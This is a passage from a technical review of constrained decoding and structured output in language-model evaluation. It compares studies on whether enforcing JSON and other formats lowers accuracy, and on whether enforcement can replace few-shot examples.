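In the second arrangement, the model reasons first and is constrained afterward. *Thinking Before Constraining* calls this method In-Writing. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the software starts blocking tokens. In one version, the trigger is either the opening brace of a JSON object or the end-of-text token. However, a brace within the reasoning, for example in a mathematical expression, would cut the reasoning off. A stricter version uses only the end-of-text token. When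 the model would otherwise stop, the software makes it add a JSON answer.

The paper illustrates this with a puzzle about dancers who swap partners. Llama 3 8B makes some errors in its working but correctly concludes that Bob ends up with Helga. Without a constraint, it stops there and never gives the letter that the scoring program needs. With In-Writing, it continues and gives the final answer, "A".

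In the third arrangement, the model answers freely, and a second call, to the same model or a different one, turns the response into the required format. Enforcing the format guarantees that the scoring program can read the result, but it requires an extra call. If a different model does the rewriting, the score also depends on that model, as it does when a second model extracts the answer.

### Log-likelihood scoring as a constraint

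Log-likelihood scoring also allows only the listed responses. If the answers are single letters, picking the most probable letter gives the same result as constrained decoding at temperature zero with only those letters allowed. In the duck example, both methods would choose B. The mismatch that Wang, Ma and colleagues found between first tokens and written answers therefore applies to constrained decoding too. Forcing Llama 2 7B Chat to begin with a letter would often produce a different answer from the one it would have written freely.

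Log-likelihood scoring and constrained decoding can choose different answers when answers are several tokens long. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of complete answers. If the only two options were the valid outputs starting with x and y, it would compare 0.06 with 0.4 and choose y, while constrained decoding at temperature zero would choose x. Without length normalisation, log-likelihood scoring picks the most probable answer under the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding aims for. A program can easily score each of four options, but a format that allows any whole number or any piece of text has far too many possible answers to score.

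### When tokens don't fit the format

Formats consist of characters, words and punctuation, but models generate tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the format's parts. Özgü and colleagues give the example of an operator named "bvand", which a model may generate as "b", "v" and then the rest. After "bv", the software has to track that "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor" are all still possible. A single token can also cover several parts of a format, such as a closing quotation mark and a comma.

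If constrained decoding software doesn't properly match the format's rules to the model's tokens, it may block the tokens the model would normally use and push the model to spell the text with unusual ones. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that this misalignment can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes a decoder that intervenes as little as possible.

Constrained decoding can produce odd tokenisation even when the list of allowed tokens is correct. In an example from *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024), a pattern allows only the word "racecar", and the model writes it as "r", "a", "ce" and "car". The text is correct, but a model responds to the exact tokens, not just the text they spell, and it may rarely have seen this sequence in training.

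Constrained decoding can also make a model write the wrong number. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is about to write "89,000" when the format allows only digits. With the comma blocked, the model might add the wrong number of zeros and write "890000". The output would be valid, but the constraint would have turned a formatting problem into a wrong answer.

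### Which formats the software can enforce

Not every engine (the software that works out the allowed tokens) can enforce every format. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 JSON schemas from real projects and tested six engines on them. For each engine, they counted how many schemas it accepted without an error and how many of those led to a valid output. The open-source engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and a prompt with two examples.

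| Schemas in % | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | GitHub, 30–100 fields: accepted | GitHub, 30–100 fields: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 90 | – | 38 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 77 | 57 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 79 | 52 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 72 | 29 |
| OpenAI (its own model) | 89 | 89 | 13 | 12 |

On function calls, which have simple schemas, constraints raised the small model's two-example score by only a few points. On the larger schemas from GitHub, the engines differed widely. Outlines did worse than unconstrained decoding, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limits. OpenAI's engine rejected most of these schemas but was very reliable on the ones it accepted.

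Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An over-constrained engine blocks outputs that the schema allows, and an under-constrained one allows outputs that the schema forbids. Over-constraining is harder to notice, because every output still looks valid.

Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* looked for both errors by comparing the tokens that three engines allowed on 5,047 schemas. Where the engines disagreed about a token, the program continued the output to check whether it could end validly.

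| | Schemas rejected | Valid tokens blocked | Invalid tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance (the engine behind Guidance) | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

XGrammar rejected few schemas, partly because it accepts some rules it doesn't enforce. The result for dotjson is less impressive than it looks because Dottxt, which sells the engine, ran the test. Dottxt also excluded more than three million of dotjson's disagreements, and even more for the other two engines, as intentional departures from the standard. The test would also miss any error that all three engines share. Geng and colleagues' ranking has a similar problem, because it puts Guidance first and several of them work at Microsoft, where Guidance was developed.

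Gaps in schema coverage are still common in 2026. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The others used rules it didn't support, such as requiring all items in a list to be different. Even on the schemas that compiled, enforcement raised a small Qwen model's share of valid outputs only from 92.1% to 95.2%.

In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found that enforcing a schema reduced the number of valid outputs. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each company's enforced mode. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 to 77. Most of the net loss came from the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only part of the prompt but which all three companies' systems rejected in enforced mode.

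These limits rarely affect benchmarks that need only a letter or a number as the answer. They matter more for tests of data extraction and tool use, where the answer has a complex structure.

### Speed and memory

Constrained decoding takes time to compile the format and to find the allowed tokens at each step. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, Outlines took a median of 3.5 seconds to compile a schema, while Guidance took almost none because it does the work during generation. Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 30 with Outlines or llama.cpp, and six with Guidance. When the format allows just one continuation, such as the name of the next field, Guidance inserts it without running the model.

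Newer figures suggest that constrained decoding now adds very little time per token for JSON. *GRID* (2026) measured an average of 20 microseconds per step for llguidance and 101 for XGrammar. Even 101 microseconds would add less than 1% to a 15-millisecond step. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most schemas within a millisecond.

Storing the allowed tokens for every state can take a lot of memory. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that these tables take 77 megabytes for a schema with five fields and 1.5 gigabytes for a form with 96 fields. Its method recomputes the allowed tokens on the GPU at each step, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds. It needs at most about a megabyte per format, plus a few megabytes that all formats share.

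### JSON mode and strict enforcement

Commercial interfaces offer several similar-sounding settings for structured output. JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, is meant to produce valid JSON of any kind. If a scoring program looks for a field named "answer", it will fail to extract the answer from `{"result": "eighteen"}`, even though this is valid JSON. Structured Outputs, introduced in 2024, uses constrained decoding to enforce a particular schema. OpenAI had also trained the model it released at the time to follow complex schemas. On the company's own test, the model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added.

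Sources disagree about whether JSON mode guarantees valid JSON. Kurt describes it as a result of fine-tuning that guarantees nothing about the output. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that JSON mode and Structured Outputs both ensure valid JSON, and recommends Structured Outputs, the stricter mode, wherever possible. On either account, a study that used only JSON mode did not test schema enforcement.

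Google and Anthropic have similar strict modes, called "response schema" and "JSON outputs". In the tests for *The Format Tax*, Anthropic's and xAI's interfaces could enforce only JSON, while OpenAI's could also enforce other formats. An evaluator who wants a plain closing line such as "ANSWER: C" may therefore have to ask for it in the prompt or switch to JSON.

Strict enforcement is optional in OpenAI's function calling. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI explaining why. The first request with a new schema is slow (in 2024, it usually took under ten seconds longer but could take an extra minute), some schemas are unsupported, and failures are "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

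A strict mode can also fail to return a complete answer. The model may refuse the request, which OpenAI's interface reports separately, or reach the token limit before it closes the last bracket. An evaluator has to decide how to count each case.

When the JSON is valid but the answer in it is wrong, OpenAI's announcement recommends splitting the task into simpler parts or adding examples to the prompt.

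## Whether forcing a format lowers accuracy

When a model gives a wrong answer in valid JSON, the format may have caused the mistake, or the model may have got the question wrong anyway. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how often the format is the cause. Many of their comparisons are between free text and enforced JSON. Enforcing JSON in these comparisons means both adding a format request to the prompt and having the software block tokens, and either change could lower accuracy.

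### Early losses and a rebuttal

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with several kinds of structured output on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Their most striking losses were on GSM8K:

| GSM8K accuracy in % | Free text | JSON requested | JSON with set fields requested | JSON that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
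| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

None of these tests enforced the format, so the losses came from requesting it. Most of Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point drop probably came from failures to extract its answers, since 60% of its JSON couldn't be parsed. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's results support them, since it lost 27 points even though nearly all of its JSON could be parsed.

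Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, which did worse than a plain request for JSON on Last Letter, the task of joining the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before reasoning. On classification, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, improved markedly at choosing among 49 diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers, but JSON mode alone usually guarantees at most valid JSON, not an answer from a list.

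Only one of the experiments used strict schema enforcement. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% on GSM8K in free text, 87.2% when prompted for JSON, and 91.7% when OpenAI's Structured Outputs enforced a schema. It also scored slightly higher with enforcement than with the prompt alone on the other two reasoning tasks. Those two differences were small compared with the variation between prompts, but they give no evidence that blocking tokens lowered accuracy.

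Kurt replied for Dottxt that the original prompts were not comparable. The free-text prompt for Last Letter spelled out the closing phrase. The JSON-mode prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" and mentioned neither JSON nor the names of the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with the fields and a solved example, and ran Llama 3 8B with and without enforcement:

| Llama 3 8B, accuracy in % | Not enforced | Enforced |
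|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77 | 78 |
| Last Letter | 73 | 77 |
| Shuffled Objects | 41 | 44 |

These gains are too small to support Kurt's conclusion that structured generation improves performance. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a four-point gain is six questions, and the margin of error for the difference between two independent runs is about ten points. Dottxt also sells constrained-decoding software, so it has an interest in a positive result. The results are better evidence that enforcement did not greatly lower accuracy once the prompt explained the format.

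Kurt also rescored the free-text responses that Tam and colleagues had recorded on Last Letter for one of their single-example prompts. Llama 3 8B scored 35% when a strict pattern extracted the answers, 57% when Claude 3 Haiku extracted them, as in the original study, and 61% with a set of looser patterns. The looser patterns accepted answers such as "AAA R" and "e-S-S-E". Kurt wrote them after looking at these responses, so they would probably do less well on new ones. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found an even wider spread on GSM8K, where the same Qwen3-8B responses scored from 54.6% to 90.4% under three extraction rules.

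The example in that Last Letter prompt had only two names, while the questions had four. Kurt corrected the example and ran the model again. The score rose from 35% to 65% with the strict pattern, but only from 61% to 66% with the looser patterns, so the correction helped mostly by making answers easier to parse. When Kurt also enforced the format, the score was 68%.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

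*The Format Tax* tested the two changes separately on a much larger scale. The researchers ran ten models on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with a place for reasoning before the answer, and repeated each prompt with the format enforced. They gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was invalid.

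| Average accuracy | Free text, in % | Change with a format request | Change with request and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
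| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the first six models, which are open-weight, the researchers examined 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, requesting the format produced the effect even without enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%.

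The 36-to-3 count understates the harm from enforcement, because a small but real loss often fails a significance test. On average, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6, so enforcement accounted for almost 30% of the total loss. Enforcement mattered more in some settings, such as when the open models answered MATH-500 in JSON. There, they lost an average of about 6.6 points with the request and 11 with enforcement.

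The three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on ZebraLogic in all four formats. But enforcing formats other than JSON sharply lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy. On MATH-500, it fell by 59 points when software enforced XML, compared with under three when the prompt requested it. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5 nano, its predecessor, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint. The researchers think OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON.

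Scoring accounted for part of the apparent loss here too. The researchers first scored MATH-500 answers with a program, then switched to a language model that judged whether two expressions were equivalent. The average loss shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, because the program had missed correct answers in every format, but more of them in structured output than in free text.

Adding examples did not close the gap. For JSON, the six open models lost an average of 4.7 points across the three tasks when the prompt included the schema, and 5.8 when it also included two solved examples. Two examples may be too few for some of these tasks, but the models evidently did not lose points because they misinterpreted the format.

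The researchers link the losses to changes in response length. Structured responses were shorter than free-text ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. A correct free-text answer was most likely to become a wrong structured one when the structured response was much shorter or much longer. This pattern was almost the same whether or not the format was enforced. Some answers probably changed by chance, because the models ran at temperature 1 with one response per question, and a second free-text run would also have changed some answers.

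Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, found similar evidence with a different kind of test, which asked models to choose from many equally good options, such as colours. Requesting JSON moved the choices toward the most common ones, and enforcing the schema did not narrow them further. The study shows that requesting a format can by itself change what a model answers, but it can't show a loss of accuracy because the questions have no wrong answers.

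### A proof that enforcement cannot hurt

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave a proof that appears to settle whether enforcing a format lowers accuracy. Blocking tokens divides the probability of any valid output by a number no greater than one, so it can't make the correct answer less likely. The answer becomes more likely if the software blocks even one token that the model might have chosen on the way to it.

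For example, suppose a model starts its answer with the required opening brace 80% of the time and with a code block marker 20% of the time. After the brace, it gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and all its wrong answers are also valid JSON. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% without enforcement and 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% with it.

The proof concerns sampling, but the conclusion also holds at temperature zero. If the model writes the correct answer in the required format without enforcement, then every token of that answer was both allowed and the most probable one. Each token stays the most probable when the software blocks others, so the model writes the same answer with enforcement.

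The mathematics is simple and correct, so the argument is about whether its assumptions hold:

- The format must permit the correct answer.
- The reasoning must be the same with and without enforcement.
- Only a correct answer in the required format counts as correct.

A constraint can lower accuracy when it permits the right meaning but not the usual word. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, four Qwen models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Allowing only those two words left their accuracy unchanged or almost unchanged, as the proof predicts for models that already follow the format. Allowing only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, even though those words counted as valid answers.

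The second assumption fails whenever the software constrains the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could then go either way, because the constraint may exclude good reasoning as well as bad. Their main tests covered both situations. In one, the model wrote its reasoning in a JSON field. In the other, it reasoned in free text and then gave its answer in JSON. They compared each arrangement with and without enforcement, using the same prompts:

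| GSM8K accuracy in % | Reasoning in JSON, not enforced | Reasoning in JSON, enforced | Free reasoning, JSON answer not enforced | Free reasoning, JSON answer enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.6 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |

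Enforcement never lowered the average score in these comparisons, including those on Last Letter and on a harder version with eight names. Some of the gains were enormous, but Gemma 2 9B's gain in arithmetic probably came from producing parseable answers rather than from better arithmetic, since only 0.2% of its JSON passed the parser without enforcement.

The enforced scores also combine the effects of two kinds of constraint, one that fixes the format and one that uses knowledge about the answer, such as its being a whole number or having exactly four letters. On Last Letter with free reasoning, enforcing only the format changed the score by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. Requiring four letters added between 1 and 17 points.

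Much of the four-letter rule's effect resembles better extraction. In one response, it turned "H E N E" into "hene", as Kurt's looser patterns would have done. Other corrections went beyond extraction. One model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the rule made it write "oyaa", which no ordinary extraction pattern would have recovered.

### Strict and lenient scoring

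*The Format Tax* found that enforcing a format slightly lowers accuracy, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it raises accuracy. Most of the difference comes from how they score. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if the output breaks the required format. This includes JSON inside a code block, which many evaluators would unwrap. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that this may seem harsh, but argue that an evaluator who accepts code blocks should write a schema that allows them.

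The proof applies only to strict scoring, which accepts an answer only if it is in the exact format. Suppose a model writes the correct answer in that format 20% of the time and in a code block another 50% of the time. Its strict score is 20%, and enforcing the format cannot lower it. Under lenient scoring, which also accepts the code blocks, its score is 70%, and the proof does not rule out that enforcement would lower this score.

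The averages in *The Format Tax* show roughly how much the scoring rule can matter. If valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be correct, strict scoring would give the unenforced outputs 55.7% × 57.3%, or about 32%, and the enforced ones 92.2% × 55.7%, or about 51%. Enforcement would appear to raise accuracy by 19 points instead of lowering it by 1.6. Valid outputs are probably correct more often than invalid ones, which would make the gain smaller, but enforced outputs would most likely still score well above unenforced ones.

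The reverse check is possible with Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they report how many outputs the parser could read. Dividing the unenforced score by that share gives the accuracy among readable outputs:

| GSM8K, reasoning in JSON, in % | Readable without enforcement | Score without enforcement | Accuracy among readable outputs | Score with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7 | 42.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
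| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.5 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.7 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.2 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 69.9 |

For four of the five models, the last two columns are nearly the same. Enforcement made more answers readable but seems to have had little other effect. Qwen3.5 2B's enforced score is about four points lower than its accuracy among readable outputs, perhaps because its unreadable outputs were on harder questions. The two papers' findings about enforcement on GSM8K are mostly compatible.

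Scoring doesn't explain all of the loss in *The Format Tax*, since its lenient scores also fell a little with enforcement. Its constraints covered the reasoning, so the proof doesn't apply to them. For instance, the XML grammar did not allow the characters "<" and ">" inside the reasoning, so a model solving an inequality could not write them. *The Format Tax* did not test how much this mattered.

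In both papers, reasoning inside a structured format can also do worse than free reasoning. The clearest example in Nguyen and colleagues' results is SmolLM3 3B on the eight-name version of Last Letter. With no enforcement, 97.6% of the model's JSON was readable, but it got none of the answers right, compared with 14.4% when it reasoned in free text first. Neither unreadable output nor blocked tokens can explain that gap.

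### Evidence against the decoder

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion from *The Format Tax*. They argue that blocking tokens does the most damage when the model gives little probability to the allowed ones. If the allowed tokens have total probability Z at some step, blocking the others shifts the distribution by log(1/Z) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model likely to begin with "Okay" may give an opening brace a probability of 0.01. Forcing the brace puts the model in a position it would rarely have reached on its own, and similar shifts can add up over the output.

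Their solution, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has the model write an unconstrained draft first. The software then enforces the format on a second output, with the draft in the prompt. They tested it on six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and gave credit only for answers that were both correct and valid:

| GSM8K accuracy in % | JSON requested | Requested, with three examples | Enforced | Draft first, then enforced |
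|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.3 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.1 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.1 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 |

The draft helped every model. As one would expect with strict scoring, enforcing the format without a draft also scored higher than only requesting it, except with the 14-billion-parameter model.

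The evidence that the decoder lowers accuracy comes from a separate test on MATH-500. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when asked for JSON, and 43.6% when the decoder also enforced the format. The other five models showed the same pattern, losing at most about five points when asked for JSON and a further 9 to 26 when the decoder enforced it. If these figures are right, the decoder caused nearly all of the loss.

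The decoder alone may not have caused such a large drop. The 71.2% seems to count correct answers in any form. In the paper's main results, where an answer also had to be valid, the same model scored 40.4% when the prompt only asked for JSON, slightly less than when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all of the enforced outputs were valid, so invalid output can't explain their low scores, but the way mathematical expressions were compared might.

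When Qwen2.5 7B's draft was correct, its final JSON answer was marked correct only 75.7% of the time. The model is unlikely to have miscopied a quarter of its correct answers, so the scoring program may have failed to match some expressions once they were in JSON, as the first scoring program in *The Format Tax* did on the same benchmark. The gains on GSM8K are easier to trust because its answers are plain numbers.

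Verma also blames the decoder. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3-8B result is close to the one in *The Format Tax*, where enforcement lowered the same model's accuracy by about two points more than the request did. Enforcement may therefore harm some older models more, which would also help explain the losses Reddy and colleagues found. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B showed no such loss on GSM8K in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

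### Long schemas and token limits

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing from structured formats in *The Format Tax*, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a 36-point loss for the same model. Fan tested it on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required fields for the known values, the approach, a verified solution and more. To see whether the long instructions were to blame, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose:

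| Hard MATH problems, accuracy in % | Short step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. According to Fan, formatting takes up some of the limited capacity a model needs for reasoning, so a model with capacity to spare loses nothing.

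Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which 49% of its JSON responses reached. With a limit of 8,192, its JSON score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, less than five points below its score with the step-by-step prompt. *The Format Tax* also allowed 8,192 tokens, which probably explains much of the disagreement about this model. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with 512.

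GPT-4o-mini's loss is better evidence for Fan's explanation, since none of its responses reached the limit and a higher one hardly helped. The complexity of the schema mattered a great deal:

| Hard MATH problems, accuracy in % | Step-by-step prompt | Answer field only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
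| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

A simple schema with one field for reasoning barely lowered these models' accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when JSON left no room for reasoning, but this was due to the missing reasoning rather than JSON itself. The full schema differs from the simpler ones in length, nesting and the amount of content it requires, so the test can't show which of these differences lowered accuracy.

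Fan's claim that strong models are unaffected is uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the full schema in the original schema test, but 60% and 63% in a later check. Fan attributes the change to Anthropic's servers because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable, and keeps the original figure. If the later scores are right, even Sonnet lost around 30 points. Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems with JSON, but this net loss of seven problems could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

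Fan tested format requests, JSON mode and function calling, but not strict enforcement of a schema, so these results can't show what blocking tokens does. The interface still made a large difference for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 60% with free text, 51% with JSON mode and 10% when it had to respond with a function call. In the last case, it usually sent only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them.

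The effect nearly disappears on easier problems. JSON changed the four models' scores on 100 GSM8K problems by at most four points. Fan relates this to a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which found that output format had no causal impact in 43 of 48 scenarios. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies confused the effect of format with that of other changes. Fan thinks real losses appear mainly when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do. This fits the small effects on GSM8K and the larger ones on competition problems, but not the heavy losses that some small models had on Last Letter.

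### Why reasoning first recovers most of the loss

These studies differ on the cause, but nearly all of the evidence supports letting the model reason before it formats its answer. In *The Format Tax*, generating a free-text answer and reformatting it in a second call was significantly more accurate than single-call structured output in 42 of 72 comparisons, and less accurate in two. In Fan's tests, a prompt that asked for free reasoning first and JSON afterward raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%, recovering 80% and 87% of their lost accuracy, respectively.

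The simplest explanation for why drafting before formatting works is that the model reaches an answer before the format can interfere. In the draft, it can write at any length, use any symbols and avoid committing to an answer too early. The formatting step is then close to copying. Reddy and colleagues' results support this, because their second step produced a correct final answer from at most 3.3% of wrong drafts.

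A draft also makes the required tokens more probable. Once the solution is in the prompt, an opening brace or a field name is a natural continuation, so blocking other tokens distorts the output less. In Reddy and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.2 1B, adding a draft raised a measure of the allowed tokens' probability from 0.46 to 0.82. This benefit may be smaller than that of having room to reason. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a draft of at most 256 tokens scored only 0.6 points higher than plain enforcement, while a limit of 2,048 tokens raised the score by 6.4 points. If the main benefit came from making the format more natural, the short draft should have helped more.

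Reasoning in a separate thinking phase has a similar effect, even though the prompt already includes the format request. In *The Format Tax*, turning on thinking significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons. At most 3% of the sentences in the thinking phase mentioned formatting, and the phase was about as long as it was without a format request. But accuracy fell significantly in 11 comparisons, so a second call was safer, though it used roughly twice as many tokens.

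Some of the accuracy recovered by the second call may come from easier answer extraction. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B scored about seven points higher after the second call than in free text, although the second call was only supposed to reformat the free-text answer. Most likely, the scoring program had missed some free-text answers, or the model had not clearly stated an answer until it was prompted for one in the second call. If so, the free-text scores on that benchmark were too low, and requesting a format reduced accuracy there by more than the study measured.

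## Whether constrained decoding can replace examples

If a second call can recover answers that a scoring program would otherwise miss, enforcing the format might recover much of what a zero-shot prompt loses. Evaluators could then leave out the examples. To test this, they would need to score the same model on the same questions under four conditions: with and without examples, each with and without an enforced format.

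### Comparing two gains

The hypothetical model from the first section shows how the test works. It gave the correct answer in 80% of its zero-shot outputs and 79% of its few-shot outputs, but the scoring program missed many of the zero-shot ones. Suppose that enforcing the format makes all of those answers readable and changes nothing else:

| Invented figures | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from examples |
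|---|---|---|---|
| Format not enforced | 65% | 78% | +13 points |
| Format enforced | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

The share of the few-shot gain that disappears is

**1 − (gain with enforcement / gain without enforcement)**

The share here is 1 − (−1/13), or about 108%. A share above 100% means that the examples slightly hurt performance once software enforces the format.

In the table, the model scores 80% with enforcement alone and 78% with examples alone, so enforcement can replace the examples. Adding examples to enforcement doesn't improve the score, so the examples are also redundant. Examples can be replaceable without being redundant. If the model scored 90% with both, enforcement alone would still beat examples alone, but an evaluator who dropped the examples would lose ten points.

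The difference between two gains is noisy because it combines the errors of four scores. If the runs are independent, its margin of error is twice that of a single score. For scores near 80%, that is about 11 points with 200 questions and about 4.4 points on GSM8K. Using the same questions in all four runs usually reduces the margin.

A fair comparison also requires that the prompt describe the enforced format and that the examples follow it. Otherwise, the examples pull the model toward one format while the software enforces another. Most of the tests below lack one of the four scores or do not meet one of these conditions.

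### One example and a constraint

The case for replacing examples comes mainly from experiments that Hugging Face and Dottxt ran in 2024. Hugging Face had found that small changes to a prompt could change scores a lot. It tested five models on questions from four MMLU subjects in eight layouts, ranging from the bare question to a question with lettered options. Each model's score varied by around ten points, and the models' ranking changed with the layout. Qwen1.5-7B scored 51.2% with one layout and 22.9% with another, mostly because of a tokenizer problem. Shuffling the same few-shot examples changed scores by up to three points.

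Scores on these MMLU tests swung with the prompt even though the tests used log-likelihood scoring, which considers only the listed answers. Dottxt suggested constraining the output to make scores steadier, but the swings are evidence that restricting the answers doesn't by itself make a model insensitive to its prompt.

The next experiment used GSM8K, where the model has to write its answer. It compared Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, with Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model built on it, using one to eight examples. When the format was enforced, scores varied much less with the number of examples, and Mistral always scored higher than Zephyr. One example with enforcement did about as well as five without it.

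.txt's *Prompt Efficiency* extended the test to six models. On GSM8K, one example with constrained decoding did at least as well as eight without it in most cases. Pearl-7B-slerp scored around 25% with one example, just under 80% with eight, and slightly higher than that with one example and constrained decoding. Seven more examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much arithmetic, so most of the 55-point gain probably came from getting the format right.

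.txt also found that, with enforcement, one example did about as well as several. This supports the view that the model mostly learned structure from the later examples, and it suggests that enforcement can replace the second to eighth. But every prompt in these experiments had at least one example, which showed the model how to lay out its working and where to put the answer, so the results don't show whether enforcement can replace the first.

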